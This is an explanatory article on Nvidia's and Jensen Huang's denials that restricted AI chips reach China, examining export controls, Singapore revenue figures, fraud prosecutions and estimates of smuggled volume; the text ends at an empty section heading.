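# Nvidia's and Jensen Huang's denials that AI chips are smuggled to China

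## What did Nvidia and Huang deny in 2025, and whom were they answering?

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors that run most of the world's large AI systems. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China, but journalists, prosecutors and rival companies have described how the chips get there anyway. On 1 May 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson mocked accounts of chip smuggling as "tall tales", and on 17 May the chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that Huang later admitted to Congress, in December 2026, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but maintained that the company had not known.

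### What the controls cover, and how a chip travels

The export controls in this dispute are US rules that require a government licence to send certain advanced chips, called restricted chips here, to China and some other destinations. According to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the 2022 ban kept Nvidia's H100 and H200 data-centre chips out of China, and Nvidia launched the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the rules. The H20 has the same architecture as the H200 but is about ten times slower. In April 2025 the White House imposed a licence requirement on the H20 too.

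Those rules covered China and a handful of other countries. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have governed chip exports to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers: close allies with few restrictions, a large middle group with some limits, and adversaries with strict controls. One purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration cancelled it earlier that month.

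Third countries matter because two or three transactions may separate Nvidia from the person whose program runs on its chip. Nvidia designs its processors and contracts out the manufacturing, mostly to TSMC in Taiwan. It sells many of them to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, which build them into computers. The server makers sell these machines, sometimes through a distributor, to data-centre operators or cloud companies, and the cloud companies rent out computing power to their own customers. Nvidia knows who its direct customers are, but it often depends on others to tell it who the final user is.

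Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country for which it had no licence. Smuggling is the narrower case of illegally carrying the chip across a border. Remote access is a separate practice, often legal, in which a developer in China rents computing power from chips that stay in, say, Malaysia. Politicians tend to mention all three together. Opening a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained of "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's denial of May 2025 concerned diversion, so even if it had been entirely correct, Chinese developers could still have been renting access to Nvidia chips.

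### Anthropic's post and the "tall tales" reply

The spokesperson's remark of 1 May was a reply to Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a blog post of 30 April about the diffusion rule. Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. It supported the rule and asked the Commerce Department for three changes:

- Countries in the middle tier with secure data centres should be able to obtain more chips, through agreements between governments that guard against smuggling.
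- The threshold for orders without a licence should come down. Under the rule, buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s, roughly $40 million worth, with no government review, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would place several orders just under that line.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, should get more money.

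Smuggling was central to the second and third requests. Anthropic called it a major threat and wrote of "documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips". It added that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries. It also said smugglers had used "creative methods" to get round export controls, including hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing graphics processors with live lobsters.

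Nvidia answered the next day in a statement to the broadcaster CNBC, which PYMNTS quoted in *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. A spokesperson said American firms should concentrate on innovation and not "tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics are somehow smuggled" under a fake pregnancy bump or in a crate of seafood. The rest of the statement was about competition. The spokesperson said that China has half of the world's AI researchers and that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic stood by its position, and its spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, that it was critical to deal with "the well-documented issue of shell companies, smuggling, and other illegal loopholes".

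Both companies had a financial interest in the rule. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad. Dyos (2025) reported in Fortune that Nvidia had just written down its inventory by $5.5 billion because of the new licence requirement, and that its market share in China had dropped from 95% to 50% since President Biden took office. On the day of Anthropic's post, Huang was in Washington urging President Trump to change the export rules (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). Around the same time, Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the diffusion rule would force American chipmakers to retreat from the rest of the world as they had from China, and that the Chinese company Huawei would take their place.

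Anthropic runs its models partly on Nvidia hardware and competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose costs rise under the export controls. According to TechSpot, Anthropic wants the chips to stay in the United States so that it has a steady supply and fewer competitors. Anthropic says national security matters more than any one company's interest, and it has at least been consistent. When the US government moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the idea to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Huang's warning about Huawei and Amodei's about China may both be sincere, but each company stands to profit from the policy it favors, so both companies' descriptions of the smuggling cases need checking.

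### The belly and the lobsters

Both events happened. On 25 November 2022 Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau into the mainland city of Zhuhai. She said she was five or six months pregnant, but one officer thought her belly looked like the third trimester. She was carrying 202 processors and nine smartphones, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022). The processors came from Intel, not Nvidia. In *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*, Liu judged from the customs photograph that they were 12th-generation Alder Lake parts. Those are the main processors for ordinary desktop computers, popular with gamers, and the controls on AI chips do not cover them.

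Five months later, on 28 April 2023, customs officers at the Hong Kong end of the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau searched a private car that was supposed to be empty. They found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot, and arrested the two men inside the car. Hong Kong Customs (2023) valued the lobsters and cards together at about 600,000 Hong Kong dollars ($76,500).

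Nvidia made these cards, but they were very different from the chips in dispute. The Register, a technology news site, identified them from the customs photograph as Quadro K2200s, and Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* repeated that identification. The K2200 is an entry-level workstation card that Nvidia launched in 2014, with 4 gigabytes of memory compared with an H100's 80. Even if the lobsters were worth nothing, the cards would have averaged about $1,100 each, while Anthropic's figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s works out to more than $23,000 each.

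Tax is the likelier motive in both cases. Hong Kong charges no sales tax and the mainland charges up to 13%, as Tom's Hardware noted, so people smuggle all sorts of electronics across the border in scooter frames, in bicycle tubes and taped to their legs. Club386's *Core blimey! Smuggler straps 306 CPUs in girdle* also attributed the belly and lobster cases to avoiding import tax. Anthropic was wrong to present them as ways around export controls. They show that people smuggle computer parts into China, but they aren't evidence about whether restricted chips are smuggled.

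Nvidia's reply was no more accurate. "Tall tales" suggests the smuggling was invented, but customs officers had photographed both hauls. Nvidia also referred to large, heavy electronics, which are much harder to hide than the processors and graphics processors Anthropic had written about. Press coverage did not clear up the confusion. TechSpot sided with Anthropic because customs had documented "these exact cases", but described the lobster cards as high-end. PC Gamer, in *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled*, was more sceptical of both companies, but wrongly reported that the smuggled goods had not been Nvidia products.

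The spokesperson's statement, as news outlets carried it, did not address the larger claim about hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had given its sources for that claim a day before the post, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a formal submission to the Commerce Department. The sources vary in quality. One is a South Korean operation that sent 53,000 American chips to China between August 2020 and August 2023. The chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, so hardly any can have been data-centre AI processors. Another is a fraud case in Singapore in which, by Anthropic's account, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The last is a January 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, on several smuggling networks that regularly handled transactions of more than $100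 million.

"Documented" was too strong a word for this evidence. In May 2025 the Singapore case was an allegation and the third item was journalism. But if the prosecutors were right, the Singapore case alone would support the figure. It concerned servers, which are large, heavy and sensitive electronics, and nobody had suggested that they were smuggled in a fake baby bump. Nvidia picked out the two silliest examples and avoided the Singapore case, which mattered most. Anthropic had made this easy by putting those two examples in its post and leaving the Singapore case in its submission.

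### Huang in Taipei

Huang's own denial came sixteen days later and was not a reply to any one opponent. He took questions from Bloomberg on Saturday 17 May in Taipei, where he was attending Computex, a computer trade show. He had just travelled through the Middle East with a US delegation led by Trump. Droulers (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* that Trump's decision to scrap the diffusion rule was about to make it easier for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy Nvidia's most advanced hardware. The rule had existed partly to stop countries like these from passing chips on to China. With the rule gone, the obvious worry was that buyers there would do so, and Singapore was already investigating Nvidia shipments. Huang welcomed the cancellation and called limits on the spread of American technology "precisely wrong".

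On diversion he made three separate claims, which he ran together in a few sentences.

The first denial was "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Taken literally, this covers every AI chip and every route, including a lawful sale in one country followed by a quiet resale to another. Saying there is no evidence of diversion is also weaker than saying none happens, though few listeners would have noticed the difference.

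Huang then turned to size, saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and that nobody would be putting one "in your pocket or your backpack anytime soon". Grace Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest product, is a rack-scale system, a cabinet-sized computer that customers buy as one unit. It holds up to 72 graphics processors and 36 conventional ones and costs millions of dollars. Even if weight deters smugglers, the argument does not extend to the older H100 and H200, which server makers install in much smaller machines. In the longer version of his remarks in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* (2025), Huang added that such systems are "fairly easy to keep track of". Tom's Hardware objected that Nvidia had also said it could not locate its chips after selling them.

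His third claim was that customers police themselves. He said the countries and companies that buy from Nvidia know that the rules forbid diversion, and because they want to keep buying, "they monitor themselves very carefully". A large cloud company with years of orders ahead of it does have that incentive, but it is much weaker for a shell company that needs only one delivery, or for a reseller two steps down the supply chain who has never dealt with Nvidia.

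Reports differ on how much Huang meant to deny. Tom's Hardware summarised him as saying that there was no evidence of diversion of Grace Blackwell chips, while Droulers reported a denial about Nvidia's semiconductors in general. Wccftech, another hardware site, assumed the denial was general and objected that diversion involves more than Grace Blackwell. Huang's quoted words favour the broad reading, because he said "any AI chip" and mentioned Grace Blackwell only afterwards, to illustrate size. A denial limited to Grace Blackwell would have been easier to defend because the product was so new, but it would not have covered the H100s and H200s that Washington had been trying to keep from China since 2022.

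## Does Nvidia's Singapore revenue point to smuggling?

When Huang spoke in Taipei, sceptics could already point to Nvidia's own accounts. NBC Miami's *Nvidia's unofficial exports to China face scrutiny after arrest of silicon smugglers* (2025) reports that Singapore became the company's second-largest source of revenue in 2024, behind the United States, and that many people concluded Nvidia's chips were passing through Singapore to China.

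The suspicion grew in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a low-cost chatbot that matched American ones in some respects. *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025) reported that US officials had begun investigating whether DeepSeek bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore. American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter asking for strict licensing of countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. Nvidia's latest accounts at the time attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore. The weak point in the case for smuggling is the assumption that the chips behind this revenue had gone to Singapore in the first place. People who assumed this reasoned that a small country could hardly be using a fifth of everything Nvidia sold, so the chips had probably gone on to China.

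### Invoices and deliveries

In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator, Nvidia explained that its table sorted revenue by where it invoiced customers, and that the goods might go to another country. It wrote that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing while our products are almost always shipped elsewhere".

Suppose an American cloud company buys $100 million of processors for a data centre in Texas through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia invoices the subsidiary but sends the processors to a contractor in Taiwan, which builds them into servers and ships the servers to Texas. Nvidia's table lists the $100 million under Singapore rather than the United States, even though the processors never passed through Singapore.

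In its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (1 February 2025), Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry relayed Nvidia's explanation that many US and European companies used their Singapore entities to buy chips for products destined for Western countries. Nvidia had distinguished purchases made through Singapore from shipments there before the DeepSeek affair. The ministry quoted an earlier filing in which the company described those shipments as "insignificant".

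In fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore, or 18% of its revenue, but shipments to the country made up less than 2% of total revenue, according to a summary of its annual accounts by the data site Voronoi (2025).

NBC Miami mistakenly valued those shipments at about $473 million. Nvidia's total revenue that year was $130.5 billion, 2% of which is $2.6 billion. The $473 million figure is 2% of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore, so somebody seems to have applied the percentage to the wrong total. Actual shipments could still have been close to $473 million, since Nvidia gave only an upper limit, but the accounts don't show that. The error makes Nvidia's position look stronger than it is. At the price implied by Anthropic's figures for the diffusion rule, $2.6 billion would buy about 110,000 H100s.

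On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue from August to October 2024, although Nvidia had billed 22% of its revenue there that quarter. Tan said major enterprises and the Singapore government used most of the products delivered. He also said that, "so far from our checks", Nvidia was billing customers in Singapore for goods shipped elsewhere, which suggests that officials had done more than read Nvidia's filings.

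In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, from late April to late July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.2 billion to Singapore, again 22% of its revenue. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, noted that this was 80% more than a year earlier. By then Nvidia was also stating that over 99% of the "controlled Data Center compute" revenue billed to Singapore came from orders by US-based customers. "Controlled" here refers to products in two US export-control categories that cover the most powerful AI processors.

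### What the billing explanation leaves open

If Nvidia's figures are right, the size of its Singapore revenue is not evidence of smuggling, but some commentators kept treating it as evidence. As late as November 2026, Tan (2026) wrote in the Straits Times article *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* that the 22% share made Singapore the biggest buyer of Nvidia's chips after the United States. The article also gave the minister's figure of less than 1%.

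Zuhair made the opposite mistake in *NVIDIA’s Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S*, taking the 99% disclosure to mean that no AI chips could be going from Singapore to China. That doesn't follow, because the disclosure concerns who placed the order, and smugglers are usually further down the supply chain.

The disclosure is weaker still because it does not specify which kind of customer the 99% refers to. Nvidia's filing distinguishes direct customers, such as server makers and distributors, from indirect customers, such as the cloud companies that buy from them. If the figure refers to direct customers, a chip sold to Super Micro, a US company, counts as an order from a US-based customer even if Super Micro then sells it in a server to a front company. If it refers to indirect customers, Nvidia has to rely on what buyers tell its server makers. In either case, the remaining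 1% of $10.2 billion could be worth up to about $100 million in a single quarter.

Chips diverted through Singapore might not appear in Nvidia's Singapore revenue. For example, Nvidia could bill a server maker in California for a batch of processors, and the server maker could sell the finished machines to a reseller in Singapore, which sends them to Malaysia and then to China. Nvidia's table would list the revenue under the United States. The minister's figure might also exclude these machines, because it covered products sold by Nvidia, and the servers are another company's products.

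The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and check that they still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Such a check is useful because it looks for the machines themselves, and Nvidia seems to have understood that paperwork could not settle whether chips were being smuggled.

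### The server fraud case

Eight days after Tan's speech to parliament, Singapore's authorities raided a group of companies and arrested three men. Prosecutors charged them with fraud the next day. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, described the case on 3 March 2025, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Investigators thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips, and that somebody might have lied about where the servers were going. Shanmugam did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, and he had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. The inquiry had begun with an anonymous tip-off, not a request from Washington.

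Anthropic's submission cited this Singapore case and gave the correct sum. Prosecutors told a court on 13 March 2025 that the transactions were worth $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). There is much weaker support for Anthropic's statement that prosecutors alleged a transfer to DeepSeek. When a Bloomberg reporter asked Shanmugam whether any chips had gone to China, and in particular to DeepSeek, he would say only that the servers had gone to Malaysia.

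Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute a company for deceiving a supplier, so the charges concern false statements. Prosecutors allege that three executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies, conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) names Dell's Singapore branch as one target of the alleged deception. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reported that Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Asus were also alleged targets. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it bought and lease them out.

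These allegations concern what buyers told the server makers that Nvidia supplies. If they are true, Nvidia could have correctly invoiced a reputable American company for every chip and still have unknowingly supplied the scheme.

The case also shows how little can be learned from a revenue table, because nobody could have spotted it in Nvidia's accounts. The $390 million is about 1.6% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025 and 0.3% of its total revenue. Those percentages are too high, because the transactions may have run over about sixteen months and the price of a server includes much besides Nvidia's chips. Between the second quarters of fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, Nvidia's quarterly billings to Singapore rose by $4.5 billion, more than eleven times the value of the case.

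The Singapore case involved a substantial amount of computing power. In November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two companies linked to him allegedly acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight processors, a common design for H100 machines, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips, more than four times what the diffusion rule would have let a middle-tier buyer order without government review.

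Five people and six companies now face charges. Alan Wei, the former chief executive of the Aperia Group, faces eleven charges, and police have barred anyone from disposing of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars. Prosecutors say Wei used more than 38 million Singapore dollars of criminal proceeds to buy it. In July 2026, lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies told the Straits Times that their clients were contesting every charge. Pre-trial conferences were set for August (Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*).

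Where the servers ended up is still not publicly established, and a table of invoices cannot show it. Police have also had difficulty tracing servers in a related inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department blacklisted the company in November 2026 and that Singapore was still investigating it. Police there were trying to find out whether servers had left Malaysia for another country. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the government complained that Super Micro had provided "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little.

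### Singapore drops out of the table

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025, Nvidia stopped reporting revenue by billing location and began reporting it by where customers are headquartered. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of the annual report it filed in February 2026, calls this "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". Singapore has no line of its own under the new method. Nvidia recalculated earlier years, so the two methods can be compared for fiscal 2025.

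| Region | By billing location (Voronoi) | By customer headquarters (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | No separate line |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The largest shift is toward the United States, which fits Nvidia's explanation. But the American figure rises by only $16.2 billion, well below the $23.7 billion Nvidia had billed to Singapore. The Chinese figure rises by $7.9 billion, or almost half, so companies based in China or Hong Kong had evidently been buying a lot through offices elsewhere. The totals don't show which offices, though Singapore is the most likely location for many of them.

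This doesn't contradict the 99% disclosure, which covered a later period and only the most powerful processors. It doesn't show smuggling either, because the table includes gaming cards and the H20, a chip Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until April 2025. But it does mean that some buyers were missing from the account Singapore's trade ministry relayed, which described Western companies buying for Western countries.

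A pseudonymous critic who has followed these figures since 2023 called the change an "accounting trick" to hide awkward export flows (kakashiii111, in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*). But in May 2025 the same writer had asked why Nvidia didn't count its Singapore revenue as American if the customers were American, which is roughly what the new method does. Nvidia would also be unlikely to hide sales to China with a method that raised its reported China revenue by $7.9 billion. The critic is right, though, that outsiders have lost a figure and that its replacement doesn't show any better where the chips went.

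Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be in a different place from the buyer's headquarters. It estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It gives no such estimate for its American customers, who accounted for $149.6 billion of that year's $215.9 billion in revenue. They include Super Micro and Dell, and Nvidia counts the chips it sells to them as American revenue wherever the servers end up.

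## Is smuggling as hard and as rare as Nvidia argued?

Invoices can't show where Nvidia's chips end up, so estimating how much smuggling goes on requires court papers, trade data and records inside China. Nvidia has argued that the machines are hard to move and that nobody gets good value by buying them on the black market.

### Nvidia's case

Nvidia developed this argument in its replies to news reports. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips into China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. The newspaper cited sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). The Financial Times also found that the B200, a processor from the new Blackwell generation, was widely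 available on the Chinese black market. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that "trying to cobble together datacenters from smuggled products is a losing proposition" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The spokesperson said that data centres need service and support, which Nvidia provides only for authorised products.

Nvidia's argument has some merit. Parts fail all the time in a large data centre, and a company that has spent $100 million on machines without a warranty has to find its own engineers and spare parts. A Chinese developer can often rent the same processors legally in Southeast Asia, from an operator that Nvidia does support, so it needs a good reason to buy smuggled ones.

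The $1 billion, measured at black-market prices, was also only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter from late April to late July 2025. PC Gamer noted that the Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia knew about the trade or took part in it.

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, dealers allegedly set up a working data centre outside China, waited until inspectors had seen it, then took it apart and carried the servers over the border in suitcases. Nvidia said that it had seen no "substantiation" of such "phantom datacenters" and that the idea seemed far-fetched, though it would pursue any tip. Gizmodo mocked how specific this denial was. But the story relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia had some reason to doubt such an elaborate scheme.

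By 2026 Nvidia was mostly arguing that smuggled chips were a bad buy, which assumes that some chips are smuggled. A spokesperson told Fortune that diversion was "a recipe for failure" (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In June Huang called smuggled chips a "dead end", according to The Next Web (2026). A month later a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was a "nonstarter" and that even small shipments were subject to thorough review (*Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*).

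### Does weight stop smugglers?

Huang was right that nobody will put a Grace Blackwell system in a backpack, but freight companies carry loads of that size every day, including the racks that Nvidia's partners sell lawfully. The GB300 NVL72, a later version of the same rack, stands two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. That is about the weight of a family car, and Morales pointed out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'There's no evidence'* that criminals smuggle stolen cars and SUVs across borders.

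A server's weight matters less because smugglers don't have to hide the machine. In the Singapore case and the larger American cases below, prosecutors say the defendants lied about the buyer instead. A server with a plausible invoice can travel to Malaysia or Thailand as ordinary cargo, so smugglers only have to conceal where it goes next.

Smugglers don't need to buy racks. Nine eight-processor servers contain as many processors as one 72-processor rack, although the rack connects them more closely. The smugglers in the DeepSeek story reportedly preferred the eight-processor servers, which The Decoder described as easier to transport and maintain.

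Trade records suggest much smaller loads get through too. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. At the price implied by Anthropic's figures, the average shipment was worth about as much as 11 H100s, so a typical shipment may have been a single server.

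### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg used loan documents to trace a GB300 rack to a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and pledged hardware at the site as collateral, including a rack with a serial number. Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) explained that Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the rack came from Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Both machines use Blackwell chips, which have always needed a US licence to go to China.

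Documents are weaker evidence than a sighting, because a dishonest borrower could pledge a machine it doesn't have, though the serial number makes that less likely for the GB300. Gigabyte says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). If one of them then went to Shanghai, someone diverted the same kind of machine that Huang had used to argue that diversion was hard.

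It is not clear who moved the hardware. The data centre has links to Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore cloud company, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed sent it. Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*.

A few days later the New York Times reported a larger search of the same kind. Its reporters read hundreds of pages of filings to China's central bank about machines that companies had pledged as collateral for loans. The filings don't mention Nvidia, but they list serial numbers, which the reporters compared with records on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte. They found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province, according to *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China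 linked to Alice Huang* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the article. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips. Washington has allowed sales of the H200 to China since December 2025, but many of the filings were earlier. Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies, which is quite possible if the companies bought the servers through middlemen.

The loans also count against Nvidia's economic argument. The lenders, one of which belongs to a Shanghai government agency, accepted machines that Nvidia refuses to service, so they presumably expected the machines to keep working or to be resellable. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research group Epoch AI, put resale prices at up to twice what the server maker charged. One broker allegedly resold about $50 million worth of hardware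 for $103 million. Buyers who pay that much have evidently decided they can manage without Nvidia's support, though their machines may well do less work than the same number of authorised ones.

### The American prosecutions

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced the arrests of several US citizens and Chinese nationals. Prosecutors say that two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. In May 2026 Gerut still described the case as a set of allegations.

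The department announced a bigger case on 8 December 2025. In a letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said it involved exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hao Global, a company at the centre of the case, admitted its part in a plea deal. According to Epoch AI's list of cases, the deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. At the price used above, those chips would cost about $42 million, so a large part of the $160 million worth of chips probably never arrived.

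The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. They have not charged Super Micro itself. Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia. The only specific figure they give for China is $510 million of that, which allegedly went there in April and May 2025. But prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the front company ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did.

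Thailand's limited data-centre capacity is another reason to doubt that the servers stayed where they were supposed to be. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received them. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

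Taiwanese prosecutors have been investigating similar schemes under local fraud laws. In July 2026 they detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying business documents, Tom's Hardware reported, but they have not accused Nvidia of anything.

Nvidia can point to a case in which the safeguards worked. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, a businessman in Atlanta, allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, of which 600 contained chips that needed a licence for China. He and two partners had allegedly invented a buyer in Thailand. When one partner drafted a pitch that mentioned Chinese customers, another replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." A supplier's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. Nvidia says that its due diligence has led to prosecutions. This supports its argument, but it is hard to know what share of attempts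 the checks catch, and any estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on that share.

### How many chips?

Besides the 50 shipments, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low, because it looked at only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Its findings are good evidence that smuggling happens but are little help in estimating how much.

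The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases.

Epoch AI made a similar estimate in April 2026 for the period up to the end of 2025, using two methods. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. These came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

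The second calculation used evidence from the Chinese market. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found by the volume each might sell in a year, then added an estimate for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI combined the two results into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

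The agreement between the two calculations offers limited reassurance because both ranges are so wide. The first depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI set at about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Super Micro and Megaspeed also make up almost nine-tenths of the list of cases, and the Megaspeed entry consists of chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all of them. If that is correct, the list shrinks by about two-fifths, though Epoch AI's model does allow for none of the Megaspeed chips having reached China.

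These estimates aren't independent of one another either. Epoch AI based its market calculation on the CNAS model, which Erich Grunewald helped write. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure and put the total through the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

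### Smuggled chips and rented ones

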